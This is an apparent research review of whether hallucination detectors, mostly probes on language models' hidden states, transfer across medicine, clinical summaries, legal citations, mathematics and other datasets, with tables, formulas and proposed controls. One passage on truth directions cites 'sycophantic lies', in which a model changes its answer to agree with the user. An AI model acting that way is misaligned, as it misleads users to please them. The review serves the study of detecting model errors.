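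The result for changed relations is encouraging, given that Obeso's labels may miss such errors. But every statement contained an error, so the test doesn't measure how often FAVA would mark correct text. The scoring also ignores numbers and words shorter than four letters. The researchers would have to drop a statement whose only error was "600 mg", so the test can't show whether FAVA finds a wrong dose.

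General models can also help when they can compare the text with evidence. Chen's group split each statement into clauses and checked each clause against the source with a general-purpose entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. The model ranked a clause containing the error first in 62% of statements, compared with 42% for a random choice. The group's earlier detector, a much more complex method that breaks text into medical facts, did no better than chance at locating errors.

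Errors in less artificial answers were much harder to mark. The group took 40 hallucinated answers from MedHallu, a medical benchmark, and had three language models propose the false spans. The models largely agreed, but a human expert accepted only 1 of the 18 spans checked. Most of the answers reversed the conclusion of a study. One claimed that the type of shin component in a knee implant doesn't affect alignment and that the thigh component is decisive, but the source found the opposite. No single word in such an answer is wrong, so a warning about the whole claim would help a reader more.

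### Clinical summaries

Hospitals need to check a patient's discharge summary against the medical record. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) developed a protocol for marking errors in these summaries. Annotators treat one document, the account of the patient's hospital stay, as the only truth about the patient, so a doctor's true remark about the patient's usual heart medicine can count as unsupported if it came from elsewhere in the record. They allow general advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed, even when that document doesn't mention it.

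*Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) trained token-level detectors on two medical experts' labels of 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by language models. An observer model processes each summary with and without the hospital account, and a classifier learns from how the observer's predictions and internal signals change. The size of the change in the observer's raw output scores was the most consistently useful signal. The table gives the PR-AUC for each observer, with biomedical models next to their nearest general counterparts.

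| Observer | Summaries by doctors | Summaries by models |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.602 | 0.307 |
| BioMistral-7B (biomedical) | 0.548 | 0.281 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.514 | 0.276 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (biomedical) | 0.503 | 0.290 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.393 | 0.194 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (biomedical) | 0.360 | 0.207 |
| Guessing | 0.073 | 0.021 |

Biomedical training gave the observers no consistent advantage, and the 70-billion-parameter models did worse than the smaller ones. The smaller models' success is consistent with the RAGTruth results, where observer size mattered little. The largest models may have done worse because the researchers sampled a similar number of layers from every model, and so covered a smaller share of the deeper ones. Each test split had only about 20 summaries, so small differences between observers may be due to chance.

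These detectors were trained and tested on the same kind of clinical text, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer from general facts. The researchers also adapted eight general methods, and the best of these reached only 0.13 on the doctors' summaries. But none of the eight was trained on labelled hallucinations, so their low scores don't show that a general hallucination detector would fail. A better test would run LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth's news and restaurant data, on these summaries without further training, but nobody seems to have published that result. According to Xiao, Soni and Wang, these are the only two public sets of clinical summaries with span labels, so there is little other data for such a test.

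Transfer within medicine can look much easier. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) trained a classifier on text about clinical trials, where it had an AUC of 0.95. It scored 0.96 on paragraphs about other medical disorders, but those paragraphs were synthetic, and each had one label for the whole paragraph. The higher score on unfamiliar text suggests that the synthetic errors were easy to recognise.

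### Legal citations

Recent legal benchmarks test whether general language models can check claims and citations when prompted, but none tests a trained span detector. For *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) built 3,396 short claims about decisions by New York's highest court. Some claims are correct, some contradict the decision, and others add something that the decision never mentions. The models received the full decision and one claim, and the best reached 97% accuracy. The models were worse at recognising missing support than contradictions, and did worst when a claim mentioned a plausible case that the decision never cited.

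Legal briefs are harder because the checker first has to find the cited case. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into excerpts from real appeal briefs and added case summaries written by language models. GPT-5, working as an agent with legal search tools, caught 84% of the errors, but its F1 was 0.55, which implies that only about 41% of its alarms were right. It caught 53% of wrong page references, such as page 511 instead of 514. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) also reports that models accept citations that give the right case but the wrong page.

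A probe with no access to the case would probably be even less likely to catch such an error, since that requires information about what is on each page. It is more likely to catch invented cases, especially if the real ones are famous. But newer models tend to cite less famous cases. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 citations, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. Training on the landmark cases in Obeso's data may therefore not prepare a probe well for the citations that lawyers now have to check.

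Liu's briefs could provide the missing test, because the researchers know which part of each citation they changed. They could score an existing span detector on whether it marks the false case name, quotation or page number. Contracts would need new data, because there seems to be no published span-level test on them. An error in a contract might be a missing exception or a changed deadline, and a detector would usually need the agreed terms to recognise it.

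## Do detectors trained on facts find errors in mathematics?

Detectors trained on facts can sometimes predict that a mathematical solution ends in a wrong answer, but there is no good evidence that they can find the step that went wrong. In the most encouraging test, probes trained on names, dates and other entities predicted wrong final answers with an AUC of about 0.85 to 0.88. Two other studies, which also scored whole answers, trained probes on question-answering data and got results close to guessing on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

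### Wrong dates and wrong steps

In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1871", the year is wrong by itself, and replacing it with 1867 repairs the sentence. Mathematical errors are often different. Suppose a school buys 12 boxes of 8 pencils, gives 20 pencils away and shares the rest equally among 4 classes. A model works out how many each class gets:

1. 12 × 8 = 96
2. 96 + 20 = 116
3. 116 ÷ 4 = 29

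Every calculation is correct, but line 2 mistakenly adds the 20 pencils instead of subtracting them. No number in that line is false in the way that 1871 is. Line 3 follows correctly from line 2, so its answer is 29 instead of 19.

Most errors in mathematics seem to be reasoning errors. *HalluGuard* (2026) classed about 98% of 1,985 wrong answers to Math-500 problems this way, so a probe that could only recognise false facts would miss most of them.

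It is also less obvious what to label. An annotator could mark only line 2, or both line 2 and line 3. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of label. In long reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of the steps introduced an error, while at 59% the reasoning so far had gone wrong. A detector can do well on the second label just by picking up signs that a solution has gone wrong, without locating the error.

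### The MATH test

Obeso and colleagues tested their probes on 500 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. Each Llama model wrote one solution per problem, and a language model judged whether the final answer was right. The probes had been trained only on labels for entities in long answers and for answers to trivia questions.

The strongest baseline was semantic entropy, which here measures how much the final answers of ten extra solutions disagree:

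$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the ten answers in group $c$, where each group contains answers with the same meaning. If all ten solutions to the pencil problem give 19, the entropy is 0. If seven give 19 and three give 29, the entropy is 0.61.

The table gives the AUC for each method, with recall at a 10% false positive rate in brackets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
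|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.714 (0.16) | 0.780 (0.43) |
| Token entropy | 0.782 (0.45) | 0.689 (0.32) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.852 (0.58) | 0.793 (0.40) |
| Linear probe | 0.845 (0.57) | 0.864 (0.69) |
| LoRA probe | 0.885 (0.69) | 0.875 (0.65) |

On the larger model, both probes clearly beat semantic entropy. On the smaller one, the linear probe scored 0.007 lower than semantic entropy, a difference too small to be meaningful with 500 problems. Even if the two perform equally well, the probe is preferable because semantic entropy needs ten extra solutions. Semantic entropy may do worse on the larger model because it misses errors that a model repeats every time, and Tan and colleagues found that such errors make up a greater share of the total in larger models.

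These are good results for probes trained on entities. Obeso's group suggests the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness, but says this needs further study.

### What else could predict a wrong answer?

The test checks whether the highest token score in a solution predicts a wrong final answer, wherever that score falls. The probes were also trained on trivia answers, so they may mostly react to the final answer. In the pencil problem, a high score on "29" would correctly flag the solution as wrong but highlight line 3, where the division is correct. The paper's appendix shows token scores for only one MATH solution, which isn't enough to tell how often the highest score falls on the faulty step.

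Differences in solution length could also raise the AUC. Suppose each token in a correct solution has a 0.1% chance of getting a stray high score. A 200-token solution would contain at least one such score 18% of the time, and a 600-token solution 45% of the time. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, they would tend to have higher maximum scores even if the probe's scores were unrelated to mathematical errors. But perplexity and token entropy use the same maximum and do worse than the probes, so length probably doesn't explain the whole result.

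Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Models fail more often on hard problems, and a probe could respond to advanced notation or an unfamiliar topic without checking any step. Ashuach and colleagues, whose probes use only the question, reduced the questions to their named entities and nouns and could still predict much of the models' success on MATH. Another model's hidden states predicted success as well as the model's own, which suggests that the signal comes largely from the problem.

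Nobody seems to have run these controls on a probe trained on facts, but two studies ran similar ones on probes trained on mathematics. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked. On long solutions by two Qwen3 models, the probe had an AUC of 0.81 and the text classifier 0.77 to 0.78. Using the hidden states improved performance somewhat, but most of it could be achieved with simple features of the text.

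*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared probe scores for several solutions to the same problem, so difficulty alone can't explain the gap between wrong and correct solutions. Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions averaged 0.56 and its correct ones 0.36. For Qwen2.5-14B the averages were 0.50 and 0.45, a much smaller gap. Each comparison used only 13 to 24 problems.

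The same study found that a probe could predict failure from the first step of a solution. On 89 solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, the hidden state after that step gave an AUC of 0.787, against 0.800 for the complete solution. Yuan's group conclude that models detect their own errors internally. I think this is prediction rather than detection, because in many of these solutions the model had probably not made the error by the end of the first step. If Obeso's probes work in a similar way, they could give a high score to the opening line of a solution that goes wrong much later.

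### Near-chance results on GSM8K

Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes on two of three datasets and tested them on the third. The datasets were TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. All the answers and hidden states came from Gemma 3 12B, so this did not test transfer between models. The table gives AUCs for one label per answer.

| Held-out dataset | Linear probe | With learned prompt vectors |
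|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| GSM8K | 0.568 | 0.516 |

The learned vectors helped when training and test questions came from the same dataset. Here they helped on TriviaQA but not on GSM8K. The GSM8K difference could be due to chance, because a model of this size probably solves most of the 1,319 test problems, which leaves few wrong answers to rank.

The linear probe also transferred poorly to trivia and medicine, and GSM8K was actually its best held-out dataset. Errors on GSM8K aren't unusually hard to predict either. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes on GSM8K itself, the AUCs on three Qwen3 models were between 0.70 and 0.88. They suggest that the datasets differ too much in answer format and type of error for probes to transfer well. Gemma had to answer briefly on TriviaQA, give only a letter on MedQA and work step by step on GSM8K. A probe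 that uses one hidden state near the end is therefore applied to the end of a name on TriviaQA, a letter on MedQA and a number on GSM8K.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, also found poor transfer to GSM8K. They used the hidden state at the end of a question, before the model had written anything. Their probe is the average hidden state for questions the model later answered correctly minus the average for those it got wrong. Trained on TriviaQA, the probe had an AUC on GSM8K of 0.534 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.499 for Llama 3.3 70B and between 0.55 and 0.60 for the four other models. For the two Llama models, it did much better on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", with AUCs of 0.858 and 0.835.

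Models can often recall the answers to simple sums, as they can with trivia. GSM8K problems usually need several steps, and the models in this study got at most 44% of them right. That is low for a 70-billion-parameter model, so the models may have answered without writing out their working. On these problems, a probe that uses only the question has to predict whether a calculation will succeed before the model starts it.

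These tests differ from the MATH test in almost every respect:

| | Obeso and colleagues | Mrykhin and Malykh | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Long answers with labelled entities, plus trivia | Trivia and medical questions | Trivia questions |
| Text available to the probe | The whole solution | The whole solution | The question |
| Score | Highest of all tokens | One token near the end | Last token of the question |
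| Mathematics test | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K |
| AUC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.50–0.60 |

The training data probably matter most. Training a probe on names, dates and quantities throughout thousands of long answers covers many positions and kinds of sentence, whereas a probe trained on short answers can rely on their format. Obeso's group found a milder version of this effect with facts, where probes trained only on trivia were about 0.10 behind on long answers.

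The dataset may also contribute. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), probes for mathematical errors had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH but 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. Obeso's probes might therefore do worse on GSM8K than on MATH. Running the linear probe on GSM8K, once with the highest token score and once with only the second-last token, would show how much the dataset and the scoring rule matter.

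The layer a probe reads could also matter. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on short true and false statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes could read the truth of "The city of Paris is in France" from early to middle layers, but that of "37 + 15 = 52" only from much later ones. Obeso's probes use layer 30 of 32, which is late enough for both.

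Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on sums with one operation did considerably worse on sums with two or three, where the model has to keep track of intermediate results. A written solution includes those results, so each line may need only one operation. This should help a probe that scores every token catch a slip such as "12 × 8 = 86". It wouldn't help with the pencil problem, where the arithmetic in every line is correct.

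### Finding the faulty step

Even probes trained on mathematics are much better at predicting a wrong answer than at finding its cause. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) tested detectors on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with the first wrong step marked. A linear probe trained on the same dataset had a step-level AUC of 0.68 but identified the first error only 24% of the time. Their own detector, a recurrent network that uses the hidden states of the whole solution, had an AUC of 0.75 and identified the first error 34% of the time.

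The two measures can differ this much because the labels count every step after the first error as wrong. A detector whose score rises through each solution would rank the steps of any one flawed solution perfectly, yet it could cross the alarm threshold at the wrong step. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because a detector may get credit for flagging nothing in a correct solution. This could be why plain token entropy reached 46% accuracy with an AUC of only 0.57.

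Alvarez and Baheri also trained their detector on three datasets and tested it on a fourth. The AUC was 0.63 on ProcessBench and 0.51 on PRM800K, another collection of solutions with labelled steps. On PRM800K, the detector correctly identified the first error less than 10% of the time. For each of these tests, the training data included the other mathematics dataset and two factual ones, so a detector trained on facts alone might do even worse.

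Subhnil and colleagues had a Qwen3 model continue each wrong solution from many points, and defined the faulty step as the one after which almost none of the continuations reached the right answer. In the pencil problem this would be line 2, unless the model often went back and corrected it. They compared probes with a rule that ignores the content and always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through. This is a strong baseline because the median faulty step came 70% to 75% of the way through a solution.

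For the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained specifically to locate the faulty step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the only probe tested also did worse than the rule. The labels are noisy because they come from at most 16 continuations at each point. Averaging several probes did beat the rule in one of two settings. The hidden states may therefore contain some information about where the error is that single probes didn't recover.

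The probe that predicted wrong answers had a related weakness. On the 8B model, with a cut-off of 0.5, it missed 81% of the wrong solutions that had a clear faulty step, meaning those that became unrecoverable partway through, but only 47% of those that stayed recoverable at every point tested.

No one seems to have published a test of a probe trained only on factual spans against labelled steps in mathematical solutions. The test would take little work, because Obeso's group released their annotations and Llama-3.1-8B could act as an observer for the solutions in ProcessBench. The main measure would be how often the highest-scoring token falls in the first wrong step, compared with a rule based on length and with always choosing the final answer. Comparing the probe with TokenHD, which Min and colleagues trained on mathematical errors from the start, would show how much a detector gains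 from labels of mathematical errors.

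## Why do some transfer tests succeed and others fail?

Transfer tests mostly succeed when the training text is varied and contains errors models made on their own. They mostly fail when a detector can score well on its training data using a cue that doesn't hold elsewhere, such as the style of planted errors. Many subjects probably share some error signal, but detectors trained on a single dataset tend to miss it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from whole answers. The clearest span-level result concerns the length of the training answers.

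### Short and long answers

Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B with either trivia answers or long-form LongFact answers, then tested both kinds of probe on both kinds of text. In a trivia answer, only the entity that answers the question has a label. On trivia, probes trained on long answers trailed those trained on trivia by less than 0.05 AUC. On long answers, probes trained on trivia trailed those trained on long answers by about 0.10, regardless of how many training examples they had.

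Part of this gap may come from the number of labels, because the comparison counts training examples, and a long answer has many labelled entities while a trivia answer has one. But the gap persisted as the training sets grew, so the number of labels is probably not the main cause.

Uncertainty is also a better cue for hallucination on trivia than in long answers. On trivia, the entropy of Llama's next-token predictions has an AUC of 0.94, slightly above the main linear probe's 0.92. On LongFact, entropy's AUC is only 0.74, perhaps because many uncertain tokens in long prose reflect a choice of wording. A probe trained on trivia could therefore do well there by relying on general uncertainty, but it would struggle on long answers. A probe trained on long answers has to rely on a better cue, which would also work on trivia. Measuring how closely each probe's scores follow entropy would test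 this explanation.

### Edited errors and natural errors

In 2023, CH-Wang and colleagues tested whether probes trained on artificial errors, which take little work to label, could detect natural ones. The natural errors came from Llama 2 13B's news summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions. For the artificial summaries, they used an existing set of human-written summaries with errors edited in. For the other two tasks, they mostly edited the source and left the reply or description unchanged. For example, one reply calls Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century, but the edited source calls him one of the least well known.

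The table gives F1 for whole responses. The coin toss flags responses at random, at the rate that gives the best F1 on natural errors.

| Task | Coin toss, natural errors | Natural to natural | Edited to natural | Natural to edited | Edited to edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Dialogue | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

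Probes trained on edited restaurant data did no better than chance on natural errors, and those trained on edited dialogue did only slightly better. Probes trained on natural errors transferred well to edited data in both tasks. Natural errors are therefore the better training data here, even for a detector that will also be used on artificial ones. Summaries are the exception, possibly because the edited summaries followed different annotation rules.

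The edited and natural data differ in who wrote the text as well as in the type of error. People wrote the text in the edited data and Llama wrote the text in the natural data, so these probes also had to transfer between human and model writing.

CH-Wang's group also report poor transfer between tasks, but the results vary. On summaries, probes trained on the other tasks had F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a probe trained on the same number of summaries. On dialogue, they scored 0.81 to 0.84, barely above the coin-toss baseline. On restaurant descriptions, a probe trained on dialogue matched the coin-toss baseline at 0.71, and one trained on summaries scored 0.06. The summary-trained probe detected almost none of the errors, which may be partly because its threshold was badly placed, since errors are about twice as common in the restaurant descriptions as in the summaries.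 AUCs don't depend on a threshold, so they would show how well the probe still ranked errors above correct text.

### A direction that works only on supplied answers

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied the difference between supplied and generated answers more directly. In their main experiments, the model never writes anything. It reads correct and incorrect answers from a dataset, and the researchers average its hidden states over each group. The mean shift is the difference between the two averages:

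$$\boldsymbol{\delta}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{false}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{true}}$$

If the average hidden states were (3, 1) for false answers and (1, 1) for true ones, the mean shift would be the difference between them, (2, 0), and only the first number would help separate the groups. To score a new answer, the researchers measure how far its hidden state lies along this direction. Across three models and three datasets, the mean shift alone had an average AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.95 for a full linear probe. Removing the mean-shift direction from the hidden states reduced detection to chance.

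In a small pilot, Lee's group computed the direction from TruthfulQA's supplied answers and tested it on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B generated itself. The AUC was 0.477, which is indistinguishable from guessing at this sample size. The paper compares this with an AUC of 0.943 on supplied answers, but that figure seems to come from a full probe. In the main experiments, the mean shift alone scored 0.815 on TruthfulQA with the base version of the same model, which is a fairer comparison.

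The researchers also computed a mean shift from the generated answers and compared the two directions. Their cosine was −0.095. A cosine is 1 for two identical directions, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. For mean shifts, it also determines how far apart the false and true answers will be, on average, when the old direction scores the new data:

$$\text{average gap}=\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_{\text{supplied}}^{\top}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_{\text{generated}}=\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}_{\text{generated}}\rVert\cos\theta$$

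Here $\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ is the old direction scaled to length 1, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two. The gap on the new data is largest when the cosine is 1. At −0.095, it is less than a tenth of that maximum and has the wrong sign, so a near-chance AUC is unsurprising.

The origin of the errors probably matters more than whether the model wrote the text it reads. TruthfulQA's false answers repeat popular misconceptions, whereas a model's own mistakes can be of any kind. Reading text that the model didn't write can't be the whole cause of failed transfer, because the observers in Obeso's grid do this with little loss.

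Mean shifts from different datasets were also nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.12. When Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA's questions by category and computed a mean shift for each half, the cosine between the two shifts was 0.85. They infer that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. But the two halves also share a format and writing style, so dataset quirks would produce the same pattern. Comparing two datasets that contain the same kind of error but use different formats would separate the two explanations.

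### Recognising the task instead of the error

A detector can also get a good score by recognising which part of a dataset a response comes from. Dubanowska and colleagues found this problem in the detector ReDeEP (Sun et al., 2025). ReDeEP compares how much a model attends to the supplied document with how much the model's feed-forward layers change its predictions. It has an AUC of 0.73 on Llama 2 7B's responses in RAGTruth, scored with one label per response.

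Dubanowska's group compared it with a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Of the test responses, 82% of the business descriptions contain a hallucination, compared with about 34% of the summaries and answers to questions. The rule therefore catches 54% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 12% of the correct ones. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct responses left alone:

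$$\text{AUC}=\frac{0.54+(1-0.12)}{2}=0.71$$

The rule nearly matches ReDeEP without checking any claims. Within each task, ReDeEP's AUC was well below its pooled score, at 0.40 for business descriptions, 0.64 for question answering and 0.58 for summaries. Detectors can easily learn this shortcut from hidden states because business prompts contain a structured data record. A linear probe on Llama's last layer identified these prompts perfectly.

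The 14B observer in *Grounding Probes* had an AUC of 0.84 on RAGTruth summaries alone, where recognising the task doesn't help, which suggests that hidden states do contain some useful signal. But we can't tell from a score pooled across tasks how much of a detector's performance would transfer to another dataset.

Dubanowska and colleagues then applied detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages. ReDeEP's AUC fell to 0.52 and a linear probe's to 0.51. The probe's AUC may be too low. It matches the probe's average recall, which suggests that the group computed it from yes-or-no predictions rather than from the probe's underlying scores. The low F1 of 0.33 suggests that the probe gave nearly every answer the same label, but its scores might still have ranked the answers better than chance.

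### Answers that give themselves away

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for misleading cues on a larger scale by testing 22 detection methods on six datasets, with one label per answer. HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions supply the answers. For RAGTruth and HaluBench, models wrote the answers freely.

One control compared the wording of hallucinated and reference answers, giving more weight to rare words. Its AUC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. These figures probably overstate how much style alone reveals, because the control uses the reference answer, which a detector wouldn't normally have. A text classifier trained on single answers would be a fairer control.

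A second, more convincing experiment tested the researchers' own detector, DRIFT, a linear probe that uses changes in the hidden states between upper layers. Its AUC was 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 on answers the model generated itself. Most of DRIFT's apparent success therefore depended on how HaluEval was built.

By contrast, DRIFT and a simpler single-layer probe both averaged 0.88 across 12 models on HaluBench's freely written answers. Wording may explain part of this too. The text control has an AUC of 0.77 on HaluBench in the paper's results table, although a figure elsewhere in the paper shows it near 0.50.

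Hussain and Kantarcioglu also conclude that all 22 methods are close to chance on RAGTruth, with AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57, but one method scores 0.78 in their own table. The conclusion also conflicts with the AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89 in *Grounding Probes*. Training size is a likely reason for this difference. PARALLAX used only 500 RAGTruth responses, about 400 of them for training, while *Grounding Probes* trained on 15,090. DRIFT also has 49,164 input features, compared with 512 in *Grounding Probes*. The poor results in PARALLAX may therefore be due more to the small training set than to a lack of useful information in hidden states.

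AUCs for transfer between the six datasets were mostly near chance, but some were far below it. DRIFT trained on RAGTruth had an AUC of 0.31 on HaluBench, so reversing its scores would give 0.69. The probe had evidently learned to detect some property, perhaps related to length, that was more common in HaluBench's correct answers.

### Is there one error direction or several?

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. If a model represented errors along the same direction in every subject, a probe that found that direction would transfer well.

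Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue against a single direction for correctness across tasks in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B's own answers to seven datasets, with one label per answer. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which both test factual recall, had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well to each other. Most other pairs had cosines below 0.5 and transferred poorly, and the mathematics and biology probes were largely isolated. Performance also dropped substantially when probes were trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower cosines, mostly under 0.17, between directions for two science tests and TruthfulQA in five models.

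Low cosines between probes are weaker evidence of a difference than they seem. A cosine of 0.5 is far above the roughly 0.01 typical of two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions. The ordinary cosine also gives full weight to dimensions in which the hidden states hardly vary. Suppose one probe has weights (1, 5) and another has (1, −5), and the hidden states' second value is almost the same for every answer. The probes have a cosine of −0.92 but rank answers almost identically.

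Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this with a cosine that takes account of $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$, the covariance of the hidden states in the test data:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(\mathbf{w}_A,\mathbf{w}_B)=\frac{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\,\mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\,\mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\,\mathbf{w}_B}}$$

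This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the example, it is 0.995 if the two numbers are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.0001. In Ying's experiments, it explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly built in, because a probe whose scores closely match those of a nearly perfect probe must also do well. The measure also requires a probe trained on the new domain, so it can't predict transfer before anyone has labelled data there.

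Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others but failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, with AUCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on everything together did well on every kind, including the sycophantic lies. The group also found five orthogonal directions that each separated true from false in every domain, so two probes can have a cosine similarity of zero and still both work in every domain.

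They conclude that shared and domain-specific directions coexist, and that narrow training often misses the shared ones. However, they tested the combined probe on domains that were also in its training data, where it could succeed without a shared direction. For example, if errors in history lie along one axis and errors in medicine along another, a probe with weights (1, 1) could detect both, but it would miss errors in law if those lay along a third axis.

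Azizian's group found some support for this alternative. One probe trained on all seven datasets did nearly as well as seven separate probes, and so did a probe made by adding the seven sets of weights. Ying's group also consider that a shared direction may be only a combination of specific ones. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states along most of the specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, while shifting them along the shared direction weakened it.

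### Training on many datasets

Testing a probe on an unseen domain shows whether it learned a shared direction or a sum of separate ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this kind in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset and 54% accurate on eight others, where guessing would score 50%. They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 tasks and tested them on the same eight datasets, which belong to three tasks absent from training. Probes on Llama 2 7B were about 70% accurate, compared with 65% from asking the model whether each answer was correct. The best probe on Mistral-7B reached 77%.

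The variety of training tasks mattered much more than the number of examples. Accuracy generally rose with more tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This fits the idea that tasks share a signal of error that narrow training misses. A single dataset doesn't provide enough information to separate a general sign of error from a cue specific to that dataset. Across 41 datasets, the specific cues differ, so relying on any one of them helps a probe less.

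Most of the errors in this test were artificial, though. For many datasets, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the false answers while the correct ones came from the dataset, so a probe could learn to recognise GPT-4's style and use it on the unseen tasks. Style can't explain the whole result, because the Llama probe still averaged 68% on three sentence-completion datasets where the false answers were existing wrong options.

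*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also reports that truthfulness probes generalise well, and that more capable models have more consistent truth directions. Results on models' own errors are less favourable. Azizian's leave-one-out test used such errors and showed large drops in performance, although it had only six training datasets. The ordinary detectors in the *CHORD* study were also mediocre on an unseen benchmark.

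These results support the existence of a modest shared signal, with much of a detector's performance in any one domain coming from more specific cues. That would also help explain why Vaddi and Vaddi's neuron classifiers, each trained on one dataset, transferred poorly. None of these studies scored spans. The closest span-level evidence comes from Obeso's probes, but their varied training text already covered medicine and law.

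### Controls for a transfer test

A detector can do well on a transfer test by relying on a misleading cue, or do poorly because something other than the subject changed. Poulis and colleagues found that instructing a model to judge correctness significantly changes its truth directions and how well probes generalise. A test of domain transfer should therefore keep the instructions and answer length the same across domains. No published study seems to combine span-level scoring with all five controls in the table.

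| Control | How to apply it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen prompts | Split the data by topic or source document, not just by question | The detector has learned which questions tend to cause errors |
| Unseen generator | Leave out the generator and closely related models | The detector depends on one model's style or habits |
| Unseen domain | Leave out the whole subject, with the format unchanged | Training examples from the same subject explain the success |
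| Natural errors | Test on mistakes that models made without being asked to | The detector recognises the style of planted errors |
| Text-only baseline | Train a simple word-based classifier on the same answers, and score each task separately | Wording or the type of task explains the result |

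## Does an alarm threshold set on one model or domain hold on another?

A threshold often doesn't hold on a new model or domain, even when the detector still ranks false spans above true ones. If the new text contains fewer errors, a larger share of the alarms will be false. The detector may also score all of the new text higher or lower than the old text, so the old threshold flags far too much or almost nothing. Setting a new threshold takes much less labelled text than training a new detector, but it can't improve a poor ranking.

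### One detector at three error rates

AUC depends only on how a detector ranks spans, so a high AUC in two domains doesn't show that the same threshold works in both. Suppose a detector gives true spans a score of 0.1 and false spans 0.8 in biographies, but 0.6 and 0.9 in medical answers. Its AUC is 1.0 in both domains, but a threshold of 0.5 that separates true from false spans in biographies flags every span in the medical answers.

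Alarms can also become less reliable even when the scores haven't changed. On long answers, Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probes catch about 70% of false entities while wrongly flagging 10% of true ones. The table applies those two rates to 1,000 spans.

| Share of spans that are false | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 50 | 87.5% |
| 10% | 70 | 90 | 44% |
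| 2% | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds that an alarm is right}=\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false positive rate}}\times\text{odds that a span is false}$$

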